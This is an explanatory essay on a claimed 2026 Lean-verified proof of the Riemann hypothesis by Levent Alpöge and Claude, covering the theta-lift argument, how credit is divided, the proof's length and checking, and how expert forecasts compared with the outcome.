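Here M is the sum we want to bound, and k can be arbitrarily large. R is an error term, roughly as large as M^k would be if M were as small as the hypothesis requires. If M were 10 percent larger than that, then with k = 100, M^k would be about 14,000 times R, so the right side would have the same sign as M^k. But the left side has the opposite sign, so M can't be that large.

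The quantity in this argument involves a chain of k variables, each multiplied by the next. To do something similar for primes, Alpöge and Claude looked at chains of theta lifts. The simplest theta function is

1 + 2q + 2q⁴ + 2q⁹ + …,

in which the exponents are the square numbers. If we square this series, the coefficient of q⁵ is 8, because there are eight ways to write 5 as a sum of two squares, counting order and signs. Theta functions are highly symmetric, like the modular forms in Wiles's proof. A theta lift uses one to turn a symmetric function into another function with a different group of symmetries. This is a bit like multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix to get a new list, and one can then repeat the process.

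Each lift in the chain takes the place of one unit of multiplicity. Alpöge recalls that once they had achieved multiplicity 2, he knew the approach would succeed. They still had to decide how many lifts to use, and Claude suggested about √X for a prime sum of length X, or about a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this to astonish mathematicians, but then asked, "what else could it be?" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The choice looks natural in hindsight because the square root is also the best multiplicity in Stepanov's argument.

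The work took 41 days. Alpöge's timeline starts with OpenAI's argument on October 6. The short proof for finite number systems appears from October 19, and the next day he and Claude settled on the sum G(x). Mowshowitz dates the last entry to November 16. It is the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions.

### Dividing the credit

The table shows where the main ideas came from, as far as Alpöge's account allows one to tell.

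| Contribution | Source |
|---|---|
| Stepanov's argument with multiplicity 1, for whole numbers | OpenAI's October release |
| The short proof for finite number systems | Alpöge or Claude, or both |
| Combining the two ideas and choosing where to apply them | Mainly Alpöge |
| Using a chain of theta lifts | Alpöge and Claude together |
| The length of the chain | Claude |
| Most of the technical development | Claude |

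Maier credits Claude with the chain as well. But Alpöge writes that the ideas from the toy setting "led us to examine chaining theta lifts", and credits only the length to Claude by name.

This partly fits Tao's picture of a co-pilot, because a mathematician chose the direction and an AI then filled in the proof. But in Tao's example the AI proves a step the mathematician already believes, whereas Alpöge did not know in advance what most of the steps would be. He says Claude made tens of advances as striking as the length of the chain, and that it "far outpaced me near the finish line." He also admits he has little mastery of the kind of symmetric functions the later stages needed, so he probably could not have planned those stages in detail. Some of the steps Claude contributed therefore included a good deal of planning.

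Alpöge's account has weaknesses as evidence. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that where Claude was the expert, he is paraphrasing a summary that might make no sense. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and Maier notes that the announcement came a day after the company's stock-market debut. Alpöge rejects the cynical reading of the timing. His account is more credible because he gives away credit he could have claimed, some of it to a competitor.

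It is also unclear how much another mathematician could have achieved with the same model. Frank Calegari thinks Alpöge may be better than anyone at getting AI to prove new theorems, but in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) he says he can't tell how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

### One hard estimate

The atlas divides the proof into 14 components, which form three main stages. The first stage is arithmetic and bounds a combination of prime sums like G(x). The second is analytic and shows that this bound rules out zeros to the right of the centre line. The third is a short reflection argument that rules out zeros to the left.

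The arithmetic stage proves that there are arbitrarily large numbers Y for which the combination stays below

x^(1/2 + 9ε)

for every x from Y to Y^(3/2), where ε can be as small as one likes. For Y = 10^100, the range runs up to 10^150. If ε = 0.001, the exponent is 0.509, so the ceiling is only slightly higher than √x. The chains of theta lifts belong to this stage, along with a great deal of modern number theory.

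In the second stage, suppose there is a zero with real part 0.6. It would produce waves of height about x^0.6 in the prime sums, far above the ceiling. The arithmetic stage limits the sums only from above, but this is enough because a wave that swings down also swings up. The combination's positive weights keep the waves from cancelling. To make this rigorous, the proof uses the Mellin transform, which turns each zero into a point where another function becomes infinite. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the same argument excludes every zero with real part above 1/2.

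A strong contestant could do the third and last stage in a minute. Riemann had already shown that the zeros come in mirror images on either side of the centre line, so a zero with real part 0.4 would have a partner with real part 0.6, which the second stage has excluded.

According to the atlas, nearly all the difficulty lies in the arithmetic estimate. Lean has separately checked that the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, so the problem splits validly into two lemmas, one that the estimate is true and one that it implies the hypothesis. Unlike trivial decompositions of this form, this one makes progress, because it replaces a statement about zeros with a statement about sums, to which something like Stepanov's argument applies. But someone who had proved only the second lemma would still have almost all the work left to do.

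### Seventeen million lines, then 76,000

The Lean proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code. Volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, or about one every 21 lines, which is close to the averages in the formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups. So even this proof divides into short pieces, consistent with the first of the four claims.

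The proof is also much wider than it is deep. The longest chain of files, each using the one before, is only 203 files long, so each level has more than 800 files on average. Many agents could therefore in principle work on different parts at once.

Claude's written version was even less manageable, at more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge noticed that the proof of Theorem 1 began by explaining that a real number other than 1/2 must be greater or less than 1/2. He decided not to publish the written version. Maier reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, was more surprised by the length than by the claim.

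Alpöge expected that others would soon simplify the argument, and they did. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as a rewriting of the original and mentions a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. The compact edition is about 230 times shorter than the original, and the readable one about 58 times. The two editions differ in length by a factor of four, so the number of lines clearly depends a lot on style, but style is unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

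The original length is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the proof needs. Aryal had found that AI models tend to divide their proofs less economically than people do, and this seems to be an extreme case. The extra length did little harm to the search for a proof, because a wasteful decomposition is still valid and AI could shorten it within days. A person writing or checking all 819,000 theorems and lemmas by hand would have needed an economical plan from the start.

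### Checking without understanding

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof by an AI. Torres (2026) lists them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the theorem as stated?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

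For the Riemann proof, the answers are yes, yes, yes and no. The formal statement was already in Lean's library before Alpöge started, so neither he nor Claude could have weakened it. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, compiled all the files and ran them through Lean's kernel and a second, independently written kernel. Buzzard was still waiting for one more comparison when Maier wrote about the proof. The shorter version passed that comparison on November 26, with six kernels.

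Nobody could have trusted a proof this long without a checker. But Buzzard's questions don't include whether anyone can explain why the theorem is true. According to Maier, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end in the days after the announcement. A lemma in Lean has to be true and help prove the theorem, but it doesn't need a memorable statement, a use outside the proof, or a reason a person could give for expecting it to be true.

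For many purposes this is enough. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". These results now hold without the "if", whether or not anyone understands the proof. One example is Robin's inequality, which limits the sum of a number's divisors for every number above 5,040. The divisors of 10,080 add up to 39,312, just below Robin's limit of about 39,878. Somebody had already formalized the link between this inequality and the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, so combining that work with the Lean proof of the hypothesis proved the inequality.

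When people write an explanation of a Lean proof, they may explain a different proof. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. People then study a different decomposition from the one Lean checked. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing only Lean code, but anyone who now writes an explanation of that code will face it.

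Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Calegari disagrees. He thinks this view comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that proofs and understanding are now quite different things. In response to Conrad's complaint, a reader of Calegari's blog wrote that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either. The comparison is only partly fair, because each part of that proof was understood by at least one person when it was published, even though some parts turned out to contain errors.

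Calegari also borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of mathematics as a library that contains every possible book. In this image, Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. When a reader objected that this made Alpöge sound passive, Calegari agreed and said he didn't know how to judge the achievement. The image leaves out the search, which is the most interesting part. Nearly all the books in such a library are nonsense, so someone who finds the right one within six weeks must have had a good idea of where to look.

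### What experts had expected

In March 2026 Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because "we're pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to solve them, or else a connection found between two previously unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls Tao saying on another podcast in October, five weeks before the proof, that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and guessing that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

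Other forecasts were also far off. About a week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035. Williams reports that a group of forecasters with strong records gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. When asked, Claude gave a 0.05 percent chance of a proof in the next 40 days.

Even Anthropic had not known how a proof might go. In August, Claude had raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the centre line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, but Anthropic wrote then that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. That seems to have been right, since the proof that Alpöge and Claude found three months later took a different route.

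These forecasts matter for the argument about frameworks because people made them before they knew the proof. Tao's March statement allowed for two possibilities, and the second may well describe what happened. His October statement was narrower and turned out to be wrong.

### A wide search or a new connection

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, compares the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue searched much further ahead than a person could. Zador argues that in mathematics the search also has to be wide, and that only an AI that has learned the literature of every field can search all of them at once.

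To test this, Zador used Claude to map five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. Two came from AI (the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes) and three from people (Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture). The Riemann proof had steps in 12 fields, the most of the five. It also had the largest share of links between fields: when one step used another, the two were from different fields 29 percent of the time.

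The figure of 12 is an effective number of fields, which takes into account how evenly the steps are spread. A proof with its steps split evenly between two fields scores 2, while one with a nine-to-one split scores only a little over 1. So a few steps in unusual fields don't explain the Riemann proof's score.

But the map is weak evidence for several reasons, some of which Zador acknowledges. The program chose a field for each file from the names in it, and it sorted the files for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes more roughly than the others. The second map of the Riemann proof used a different classifier, whose labels matched a language model's reading only about half the time. If Zador's labels are as unreliable, errors alone could create many of the links between fields. If half the files in a proof within one field had random wrong labels, about three-quarters of the links between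 files would seem to cross fields.

Five proofs are also too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the subject. Zador's map describes the 17-million-line version, which may use fields that a shorter proof doesn't need.

There is better evidence that the proof is broad. In a first look on the day of the announcement, Tao wrote that it seems to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Langlands program is a large body of theorems and conjectures, including the modularity of elliptic curves, that connects number theory with symmetric functions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

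But a proof can be broad without being the product of brute force. Deep Blue could list the legal moves in any position and score the results, whereas Alpöge and Claude had no such list. Their timeline looks more like a series of analogies, in which each success suggested what to try next. A wide search may well have supplied the tools at each stage. We would need to know how many ideas they tried and dropped to judge how far that search relied on trial and error.

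Alpöge's description fits Tao's idea of a new connection fairly well. If chains of lifts really take the place of multiplicity, the proof connects Stepanov's use of multiplicity, which worked for polynomials, to the existing theory of theta lifts, much as Frey connected Fermat's equation to elliptic curves. After Frey's connection, people needed another nine years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas Alpöge and Claude found their connection and proved what followed from it in about six weeks.

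Williams thinks it is too early to say whether the proof contains ideas that will help elsewhere, because it is so long, broad and rough. The first attempts to explain it support this caution. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but his account of the arithmetic estimate rests on 13 hypotheses that the guide does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis but also leaves the main arithmetic estimate unproved. So by early December, people could follow how the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, but not why the estimate is true. Any new theory would most likely be in the proof of the estimate.

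If mathematicians later use long chains of theta lifts to solve other problems, it will be fair to say that Alpöge and Claude found the start of a new framework. But the connection may matter less than it seems to now if the simplified proofs don't require the chains.
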